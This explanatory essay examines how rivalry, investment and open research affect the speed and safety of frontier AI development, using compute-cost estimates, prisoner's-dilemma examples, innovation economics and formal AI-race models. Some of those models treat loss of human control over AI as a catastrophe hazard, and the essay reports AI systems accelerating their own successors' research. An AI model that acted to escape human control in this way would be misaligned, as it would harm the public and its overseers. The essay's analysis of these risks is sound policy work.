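# How competition, venture funding and open research shape the pace and safety of AI development

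## The three forces and the ideas needed to judge them

Three forces have done much to drive progress in artificial intelligence (AI): competition between companies, money from investors who accept a high chance of failure, and the open exchange of research. Each can change the pace of AI, which here means how quickly the best models become more capable, not how quickly people adopt them. Each can also change a developer's safety effort, meaning the money, computing power, staff and time it spends on making a model less likely to cause harm. Critics fear that the three together push companies to build powerful systems before anyone can make them safe. Defenders of markets and open science reply that competition punishes bad products, investment also pays for safety research, and publication lets outsiders find faults. Judging these claims takes some knowledge of who builds the systems and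 what they cost to build, and a few ideas from economics.

### Who builds frontier models, and what it takes

A frontier developer, or "lab", is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. In December 2026, five American companies best fit this definition: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose Google DeepMind division makes Gemini; Meta, through its Meta Superintelligence Labs; and xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. Their models differ in ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one score. Epoch AI, the research nonprofit that runs the index, also produces many of the public estimates about these companies.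 Meta is on the list more for its resources than for its rank.

A group of Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai, is close behind. Several release open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained model's internal numbers and run it. How far behind they are depends on the skill. In cyber abilities, the best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Whether a model that far behind counts as part of the frontier depends on how "frontier" is defined.

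Above all, these companies need computing power, or "compute". A model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, so the size of a training run can be measured by the number of calculations. The highest estimate on Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database, is about 940 septillion calculations (9.4 × 10²⁶) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure, many of them the newest leading ones, so a rival may well have used more.

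Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a simple formula to turn such counts into money:

cost = calculations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of that speed in use × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

Training GPT-6 Astra would take about 880 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips running for a year, and cost roughly $1.8 billion. This assumes that each chip can do 989 trillion calculations a second, is kept 30% busy and rents for $2 an hour, all within the ranges that Denain and Wu use. Newer chips do more calculations per dollar, which would lower the cost. The later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks for a score, uses chips less efficiently, which would raise it.

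Final training runs account for the smaller part of spending on compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and less than a tenth of that went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, and models it never released. Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller companies, with final runs taking 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. A follower that can learn from the leaders which ideas work might skip some of that exploration, but Denain and Wu don't claim to have shown this, since their sample has only three companies.

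Then the company has to run the model for its customers, and every use takes chips. Awesome Capital (2026), a finance blog summarising Epoch AI's estimates, puts Anthropic's total spending in 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion on compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its bill for compute and related infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

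The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips each of the five had at the end of 2025, from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The unit is the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI calls these numbers tentative, and the totals have grown a good deal since.

| Developer | Chips at end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | rents from cloud companies |
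| Anthropic | 1 million or more | rents from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | probably under half of Google's 4 million or so in operation | Google owns most of them |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | well under the 2.3 million that Meta owned | Meta owns most of them, and began large rentals in late 2025 |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | mostly its own data centres |

Data and staff matter too, but they exclude fewer people. Much of the training data is text and code from the public web. Skilled researchers are so scarce that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally courted some of them with enormous pay offers. Even so, hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, according to a 2024 study by Epoch AI.

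Only a few companies can do this because of how much a company must commit before it knows what its model will earn. The five together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the reason is not that they have bought up all the chips. OpenAI's data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts of power by the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years before. Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the frontier, but Anthropic already has the customers and the record that a newcomer would lack. Geography also limits who can compete. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China,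 as Bogaart and colleagues report.

The companies also do business with their rivals. Google competes with Anthropic and rents it chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data centre and part of its second, for up to $15 billion a year.

### From universities to the stock market

For its first half-century, AI was largely a university subject funded by governments. Researchers founded the field at a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, and from the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, supported laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Funding fluctuated, with two long slumps, now known as "AI winters", in the 1970s and from the late 1980s. Professors published their results because the main reward was credit. Companies took a central role after 2012, when a University of Toronto team won an image-recognition contest with a neural network, a program that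 learns from examples. Google hired the team the next year and bought the London start-up DeepMind in 2014. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Our World in Data, the computation behind notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, an increase few universities could afford to match.

Investor-backed companies came next. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up an arm that could take outside investment, with Microsoft as its main backer. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Investment surged after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies grew warier of publishing their methods. In 2026, several developers sold shares to the public. MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January, and SpaceX, which includes xAI, listed in June. Anthropic followed on 19 November with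 the largest share offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI remains private and has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

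### Four ideas from economics

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. If criminals use a carelessly released model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital pays for the damage, and the developer may pay nothing. A related idea is a *shared hazard*, a risk of disaster that one developer's work creates for all developers and the public. The developer bears only part of that loss.

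A *public good* is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that people can't easily be stopped from using. One example is a published method for detecting when a model is lying. Every lab can use it, so each has some reason to wait for another lab to pay for the research. Much of what open research produces is a public good, so economists expect markets to supply too little of it.

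The *discount rate* is how much less a person or company values a benefit for each year it is delayed. At a yearly rate r, a benefit worth B in t years is worth B ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ today. At 3% a year, $100 in twenty years is worth about $55 now; at 30%, it is worth about 53 cents. A lab whose investors discount at 30% will see little value in safety research that pays off in the 2040s.

A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. If every lab releases a new model twice a year, and any lab that slowed down or sped up alone would be worse off, then two releases a year is a Nash equilibrium, even if no lab likes that pace.

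### Two labs and a dilemma

Suppose labs A and B have each nearly finished a new model. Each must choose between "careful" (six more months of testing) and "fast" (release now). The market is worth 8 points. If both labs choose alike, they get 4 each. If only one goes fast, it gets 7 and the other gets 1 because of *first-mover advantage*, the lasting gain in customers, data or research speed from releasing first. Going fast also creates a risk for both labs, such as an accident that turns the public against the whole industry. For every lab that goes fast, each lab has an expected loss of 2 points from this risk.

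In the table below, A's result comes first in each cell and B's second.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| **A goes fast** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being careful too and 5 by going fast (7 from the market, less 2 for the hazard). If B goes fast, A gets −1 by being careful and 0 by going fast. So going fast is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 0, though each would have got 4 if both had been careful. "Fast, fast" is the only Nash equilibrium in the table. A promise to be careful would not help by itself, since each lab gains a point by breaking it. Game theorists call this structure the *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story of two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms.

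The particular numbers matter less than how two of them compare. One is g, what a lab gains in the market by going fast (3 points, whatever the other lab does), and the other is h, the damage that its own haste does to itself (2 points). A lab benefits from going fast whenever g is larger than h, but when both labs do it, each ends up 2h worse off than if both had been careful. The dilemma therefore exists whenever h is above zero but below g. That condition doesn't include harm to the public, so even if each hasty release also did 50 points of damage to outsiders, neither lab would have any reason, within this game, to choose differently.

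Whether real labs face this game is an open question. If a developer expects that an accident would ruin it or that customers would abandon an unreliable product, h may exceed g, making care the better choice even for a selfish company. A smaller change to the payoffs also produces a different game. Suppose a lab that rushes alone loses 2 more points because it is clearly to blame, while labs that rush together escape blame. The 5s in the table then become 3s, and "careful, careful" is also a Nash equilibrium because neither lab gains by leaving it, but each needs confidence that the other will be careful. Trust might be enough in this game, whereas in the original something has to change the payoffs, such as a *common rule*, meaning a limit on speed or a duty of care that binds every competing developer at once.

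Real labs also release models repeatedly, so each can respond to what the others did last time. There are more than two of them, they can choose among many levels of caution, and nobody knows the payoffs. The table shows how sensible companies could reach a result that none of them wants, but it cannot show that this has happened.

### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about AI often slide between three questions: what makes AI advance faster, what makes it safer, and whether faster must mean less safe.

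The pace of AI development depends on chips, ideas, talent and, increasingly, AI systems that help build their successors. Test scores give outsiders a reasonably good view of released models but a much poorer one of what happens inside the labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a lab's research AI performs, how well the lab oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

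It is harder to say what makes AI safer, partly because "safe" can refer to many different risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts these into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of human control) and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. A safeguard against one may do nothing about another. The answer also depends on whether we measure effort or results, because a company can double its safety effort and still release a more dangerous model than its last one if the model's abilities have grown faster than the means of controlling them.

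Pace alone does not determine how safe AI development is. If an investor gives a lab $1 billion, and the lab spends $900 million on training and $100 million on safety research, both pace and safety effort increase. Whether the world becomes safer depends on how well the safety research counters the risks added by the training, and on what other labs would have built in the meantime. Slowing down makes a model safer only if somebody uses the extra time to test or improve it, and a careless rival may use that time to catch up.

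The three questions also differ in how much evidence is available to answer them. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI abilities improve quickly while evidence about risks emerges slowly, so governments must choose between acting too early, with measures that may not work, and waiting while society stays exposed. Figures on pace are therefore much easier to find than figures on safety, and it is tempting to use them to judge safety as well.

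## How competition speeds up AI development

Economists have disagreed since the 1940s about whether competition makes companies invent more or less. Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that it makes them invent less. He reasoned that companies must pay for research before it earns anything, and if rivals can copy a new product at once, its price falls to the cost of making it and the inventor never recovers the money spent on research. On this view, society has to accept some monopoly to get new products. Schumpeter also thought that large firms could better afford research. Griffith and Van Reenen point out in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (2021) that this depends on how well finance works, because a small company with a good idea can borrow or sell a stake. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both raised money by selling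 stakes.

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to pay for research than a newcomer does. Suppose a monopolist earns 60 a year from its present product and would earn 100 from a better one. Inventing it brings in only 40 more, because the new product displaces the old. A newcomer with nothing to displace would gain the whole 100. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the *replacement effect*.

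Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist has more reason to innovate once a newcomer looks likely to succeed. Suppose the monopolist would earn 100 by innovating first. If the newcomer gets there first instead, the two share the market, and the newcomer earns 45 and the monopolist 30. The monopolist then has 70 at stake (100 less 30), while the newcomer has only 45. Google's record fits both arguments. It had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the public, then launched a chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's release. Google may have waited to protect its search advertising, but it also worried about the chatbot's errors.

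### The inverted U

Schumpeter and Arrow may each be right about different industries. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, across 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured invention by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin in the industry, so a score of 1 means prices just cover costs. Invention rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95, a margin of 5%, and then fell as competition increased further. The median industry was close to that peak, so many industries were on either side of it.

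Invention may affect competition as well as the reverse, because a successful inventor can drive out its rivals. To account for this, Aghion and colleagues used changes that governments had made for other reasons, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market, and still found an inverted-U relationship between competition and invention.

The effect of competition on innovation depends on how far apart the companies are. When two companies have equally good technology, fierce price competition leaves both with little profit. Either can escape by inventing something better, so fiercer competition makes both try harder. A company that has fallen behind earns little anyway, and if it catches up it will face an equal rival, so fiercer competition gives it less reason to try. When competition is mild, level rivals have little reason to get ahead, so most industries stay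 level and a little more competition increases innovation. When competition is intense, one company soon pulls ahead, and most industries end up with a leader and a discouraged follower.

Later studies have had mixed results. Griffith and Van Reenen cite studies that found the same curve in Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, a purely negative relationship in the United States and a positive one in Spain. They judge that the inverted U has held up reasonably well and that more competition usually goes with more invention, though Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper. The few direct tests of competition policy also conflict. Innovation rose after the American government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T, but a study of prosecuted American cartels found more innovation while the cartels were running.

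The curve is hard to apply to AI. Labs protect their methods by secrecy more than by patents, and a lab that runs at a loss, as OpenAI has, would score above 1, the top of the scale. The explanation for the curve is more useful because we can apply it by looking at whether the leading labs are level with each other.

### Racing for a prize

A *patent race* is a contest in which the first to invent takes the whole reward. In the version that Glenn Loury published in 1979, each company chooses how much to spend, x, and its spending buys a rate of discovery, h(x), which is roughly its chance of success per year. If V is the prize, r the discount rate and H the discovery rates of all the companies added together, one company's expected profit is

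V × h(x) ÷ (r + H) − x

A company that spends more raises H for everyone, which lowers its rivals' expected profit. Because each company ignores that loss to its rivals, it spends more than would be best for the group. In Loury's model, companies pay everything at the start, and each spends less as more rivals join, although the invention still tends to come sooner. In Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's 1980 model, companies pay as they go until one wins, and each spends more as more rivals join. Frontier labs do some of both, since they commit to data centres years ahead and pay for experiments month by month. Also in 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz argued that fewer companies enter the race when they expect a fiercer price war after the invention, which lends some support to Schumpeter.

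Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100 and each has a 50% chance of winning, so each lab's expected winnings are 50. Either lab can spend 10 on a head start, such as extra chips, that raises its chance to 70% and lowers the other's to 30%. If both do, the head starts cancel out and each lab has wasted 10.

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can spend 10 to raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points at the other's expense. If the rival doesn't spend, a lab expects 70 − 10 = 60 by spending and 50 by not spending. If the rival does spend, the lab expects 50 − 10 = 40 by spending and 30 by not spending. Spending is better either way, so both labs spend. Their chances stay equal and each expects 40, when each could have expected 50 if neither had spent. Both would spend at any price below 20, because an extra 20 percentage points' chance of winning 100 is worth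 20.

The 20 that the labs have spent between them may still benefit society. Suppose the product gives its users benefits worth 30 a year beyond what they pay. If the extra spending brings it a year sooner, users gain 30, the labs lose 20, and society is 10 ahead. If it arrives only a month sooner, users gain 2.5 and society is 17.5 behind. The break-even point is eight months. This calculation leaves out what other companies learn from the research, which would strengthen the case for the race. Griffith and Van Reenen report that in most studies such learning outweighs the profit that rivals take from each other. The calculation also leaves out any risk of disaster from haste, which could outweigh everything else.

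### How close the AI race is

The leading labs are close to level. On Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in late October 2026, and Google's Gemini was closer to the top than at any time since February, according to Mantell and Stewart in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on 9 November with 174, five points above the previous best. Epoch AI had estimated that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, so that lead was worth roughly four months of progress. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had about caught up by 17 November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put the two together at the top of the index.

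OpenAI and Anthropic were already working on their next models, since OpenAI could not have trained one in a week in response to Anthropic. Neither lab was sure how good the other's model would be, and Aghion and colleagues expect companies to try hardest in this situation.

Models with similar overall scores can differ on particular tasks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found a similar pattern using 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law, with GPT-6.2 Astra ranking first overall but performing weakly at software engineering. These differences give each lab some protection from competition, because the models are not interchangeable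 for a customer who mainly wants code.

Between September and late November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released at least six leading models, about one every two weeks: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. This pace is weaker evidence of fast progress than it looks, because a lab under pressure can release the same year's progress in smaller pieces, each as soon as it is ready.

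The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen faster than for any earlier transformative technology, Stewart reported in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's estimates from March 2025 ranged from a 9-fold to a 900-fold fall per year, depending on the task. Competition can push sellers to accept smaller margins, but even if 80% of the price is margin, a seller can cut the price only fivefold before making a loss. Any larger fall has to come from lower costs, through better chips and more efficient models. Competition may be one reason why labs looked for those savings, but the price figures cannot show whether it was.

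The Chinese company DeepSeek gives a better test, because its release of R1 surprised many people. R1, an open-weight model released on 20 January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Alibaba announced a new model on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini at $4.40 and let people use one of its reasoning models for free for the first time. In February OpenAI began to show users more of its models' reasoning, as R1 did, and Baidu said it would make its chatbot free.

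Not all of this was a reaction to DeepSeek. OpenAI had said in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January, so DeepSeek cannot have affected its release date much. The free access, the visible reasoning and Baidu's change of policy are easier to attribute to DeepSeek. These changes concern what companies charged for and showed to users. It is much harder to tell whether DeepSeek also made the next generation of models better or brought it sooner.

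### When winning one race helps to win the next

Winning a race is worth more to a frontier lab if it also brings a better research tool, since the lab's own models write code and run experiments for the next model. If the two labs in the example race twice, for 100 each time, and winning the first race gives a 70% chance of winning the second, the first winner gets 100 and expects another 70, while the loser expects 30. Winning rather than losing the first race is then worth 140 to each lab instead of 100, and each would pay up to 28 for a head start instead of 20.

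The best public evidence on the strength of this feedback is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, they found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but added that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

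METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. The data included unreleased models, but Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace.

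But the estimate depends heavily on how the scores are analysed. Other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so competition also limits what the public can learn about the pace of AI.

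If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the lab's methods. If each had contributed half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double (1 + 1 becomes 1 + 3). Improving methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, making three times the progress with the same compute takes nine times the work (3²). Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, gives a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first.

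Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which may be too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

A faster lab does not automatically build a larger lead, because its rivals have AI research assistants too. OpenAI caught up with Fable 5.2 in about a week. But the feedback casts doubt on a key assumption of the inverted-U model, that a follower always learns the leader's previous technology and so never falls more than one step behind. Aamir Hashmi dropped that assumption in a 2013 paper and found that more competition could then raise or lower innovation, depending on how far apart the companies were. If one lab pulled well ahead, the others might have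 less reason to keep racing.

### How much of the progress comes from rivalry

Some of the most important advances came from companies that faced little competition. Bell Labs, part of AT&T's telephone monopoly, invented the transistor in 1947, and Google published the transformer in 2017 while it dominated web search. A company with a secure market position can fund research that may not be profitable for a decade. But ChatGPT came from OpenAI, which had no search business to protect. This fits Kenneth Arrow's argument that a monopolist has less incentive to innovate because a new product would replace profits it already earns.

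Rivals also repeat each other's work. OpenAI's largest compute expense in 2024 was for experiments and unreleased models, and when labs keep such results secret, each has to pay to discover the same dead ends. Labs also spread their work over fewer ideas than they could. Suppose one line of research is worth 100, another is worth 45, and one lab is enough to finish either. If two labs both choose the first, each has an even chance of winning it, worth 50 on average, which is still better than a certain 45. Both therefore choose the first, and neither pursues the second. Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani reached a similar result in *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), where competing companies put too much into the most promising fields. The leading labs' shared focus on large language models looks like such a case, though it may simply be the best bet.

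In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, but they found that growth in compute contributed more to the improvement. That growth continues. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months.

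AI labs buy chips partly because their rivals do. But the compute behind notable models has grown more than fourfold a year since 2010, well before today's frontier labs were competing to sell chatbots, so rivalry between them can't have started the trend. It may have sustained that growth at a scale no single company would have paid for alone. We can't test this, because there is no industry with the same chips and only one lab to compare with the present one. There is stronger evidence that rivalry affects when labs release their models and what they charge, since DeepSeek's rivals responded to it by changing their plans within weeks.

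## Models in which racing reduces safety

To conclude that rivalry reduces safety as well as speeding up AI, we need a reason why competitors would take less care than they would alone. The two-lab dilemma gave a simple one. Researchers have built fuller mathematical models in which a competitor's level of care depends on what it stands to win and lose. Like the dilemma, these models can't show what real labs do, but they show which assumptions lead to the conclusion, and we can then ask whether those assumptions are true.

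### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random level of ability, c, between 0 and µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

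A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, enough to decide most races if µ is 1 but few if µ is 10.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning in place of another team is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e ÷ µ. But it had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε ÷ n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which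 happens at

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, while five still run a 60% risk.

In this model, adding teams increases the danger because each team has less reason to be careful. At any given level of safety, a team gains as much from cutting safety when it has four rivals as when it has one. But with four rivals it is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster.

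Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that information can increase the risk. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows anyone's ability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own ability, and 42% if each knows both. A leader who can see a rival close behind reduces safety to stay ahead.

Adding teams can also lower the risk rather than raise it. When each team knows only its own ability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

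These results depend heavily on the simplifying assumptions that the highest score always wins, however small the margin, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, relaxed both for a race between two competitors. If a small lead improves the odds without settling the race, cutting corners achieves less, and the race is usually safer. Knowing each other's ability then often reduces the danger, because competitors who find they are far apart compete less hard. But if the loser can also cause a disaster, the danger increases, because the loser is usually the weaker competitor, which takes more risks, and because each side can leave the precautions to the other.

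Emery and colleagues kept the trade-off between safety and speed as the model's central assumption. Every precaution slows a team down, and no team can get ahead by being safer. Without that assumption, the teams would have no reason to skip precautions.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

A newer paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), explains the trade-off with a model in which speed and safety use the same resources. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but slows the firm down. The first firm to build AGI stands to gain enormously, but doom harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

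The first result is that *fragmentation*, or dividing the same total resources among more firms, leads each firm to put a larger share into speed. For example, a single firm with 100 units might spend 40 on speed and 60 on safety, while four firms with 25 units each might spend 15 on speed and 10 on safety, for totals of 60 and 40. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to doom.

The second result is that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only when the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

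An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, doom is worth −200 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 40%. Building it is then worth −20 on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200), so each firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build it with the same risk, a firm that stays out expects −80, which is 60 worse than building it first. That difference would still be 60 if doom were worth −2,000 or −20,000, because the firm faces the same chance of doom either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a separate model, in which competitors race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

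Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources lower the risk of doom because the firms put enough of them into safety. Above the critical size, extra resources raise that risk. A limit on computing power could therefore make doom more likely in a market with few firms.

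UChicago Harris suggests that the model helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. The model does fit this behaviour, but an executive who expects to profit from AGI and wants rules that burden smaller rivals would act the same way. We can't tell from company heads' public statements which side of the critical size the industry is on.

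The fragmentation result depends on the assumption that the pool of resources is fixed. That assumption is reasonable for experienced researchers, or for the chips that factories can make in a given year. It fits money less well, since Anthropic raised billions from investors who might otherwise have invested outside AI. A new firm that brings its own resources can increase total spending on safety even if it spends a smaller share on safety than older firms.

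Neither of these models can show how much time is lost by racing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that competitors in such static models choose only once, so they can't see what a rival is doing and respond. The models also don't include dates for the race, so they can't show how long the competitors would have waited if they had agreed to.

### What one more month is worth

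In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models labs competing during a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A lab that uses half its compute for capability research gets through the period in 18 months. Halving that share to 25% delays the end by only about four months, partly because pace depends on the square root of research compute and partly because compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do.

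*Hazard* is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, happens if it hasn't happened yet. It has two parts: using a capable model is dangerous for as long as the use continues, and training a more capable one adds danger at each step. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both parts, and one year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard, H, is the total over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. An H of 1.39 gives a 75% chance. Three quarters of this hazard comes in the second half of the climb in capability, which racing labs get through in the last three months. Delay can help because it gives researchers more time to learn before that stage.

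A lab chooses its research share to maximise this payoff:

payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens, and the second discounts later rewards. The term in brackets is what a surviving lab expects to have.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's main case |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of labs | 3 |
| H | cumulative hazard, to which each lab contributes one Nth when they are level | 1.39 when the labs race |
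| r | discount rate | 0.25% a month |
| T | months until the lab reaches the end of the takeoff period | 18 when the labs race |
| B | value of a surviving lab without the prize | any amount |
| Π | value of the prize, which is commercial leadership | 3 × B |
| p | the lab's chance of winning the prize | 1/3 when the labs are level |
| κ | how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning | 0.075 a month |
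| π | the prize's share of what all the labs have at stake, Π ÷ (Π + NB) | 0.5 |

Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, or about 1.08. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

The *value of a month*, V, is how much the cumulative hazard, H, falls if all the labs take one month longer. Gan states it as a percentage, so a V of 1% means that H falls by 0.01.

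Suppose the labs are level and one considers arriving a month later. The payoff is the product of its parts, so we can compare the percentage change in each.

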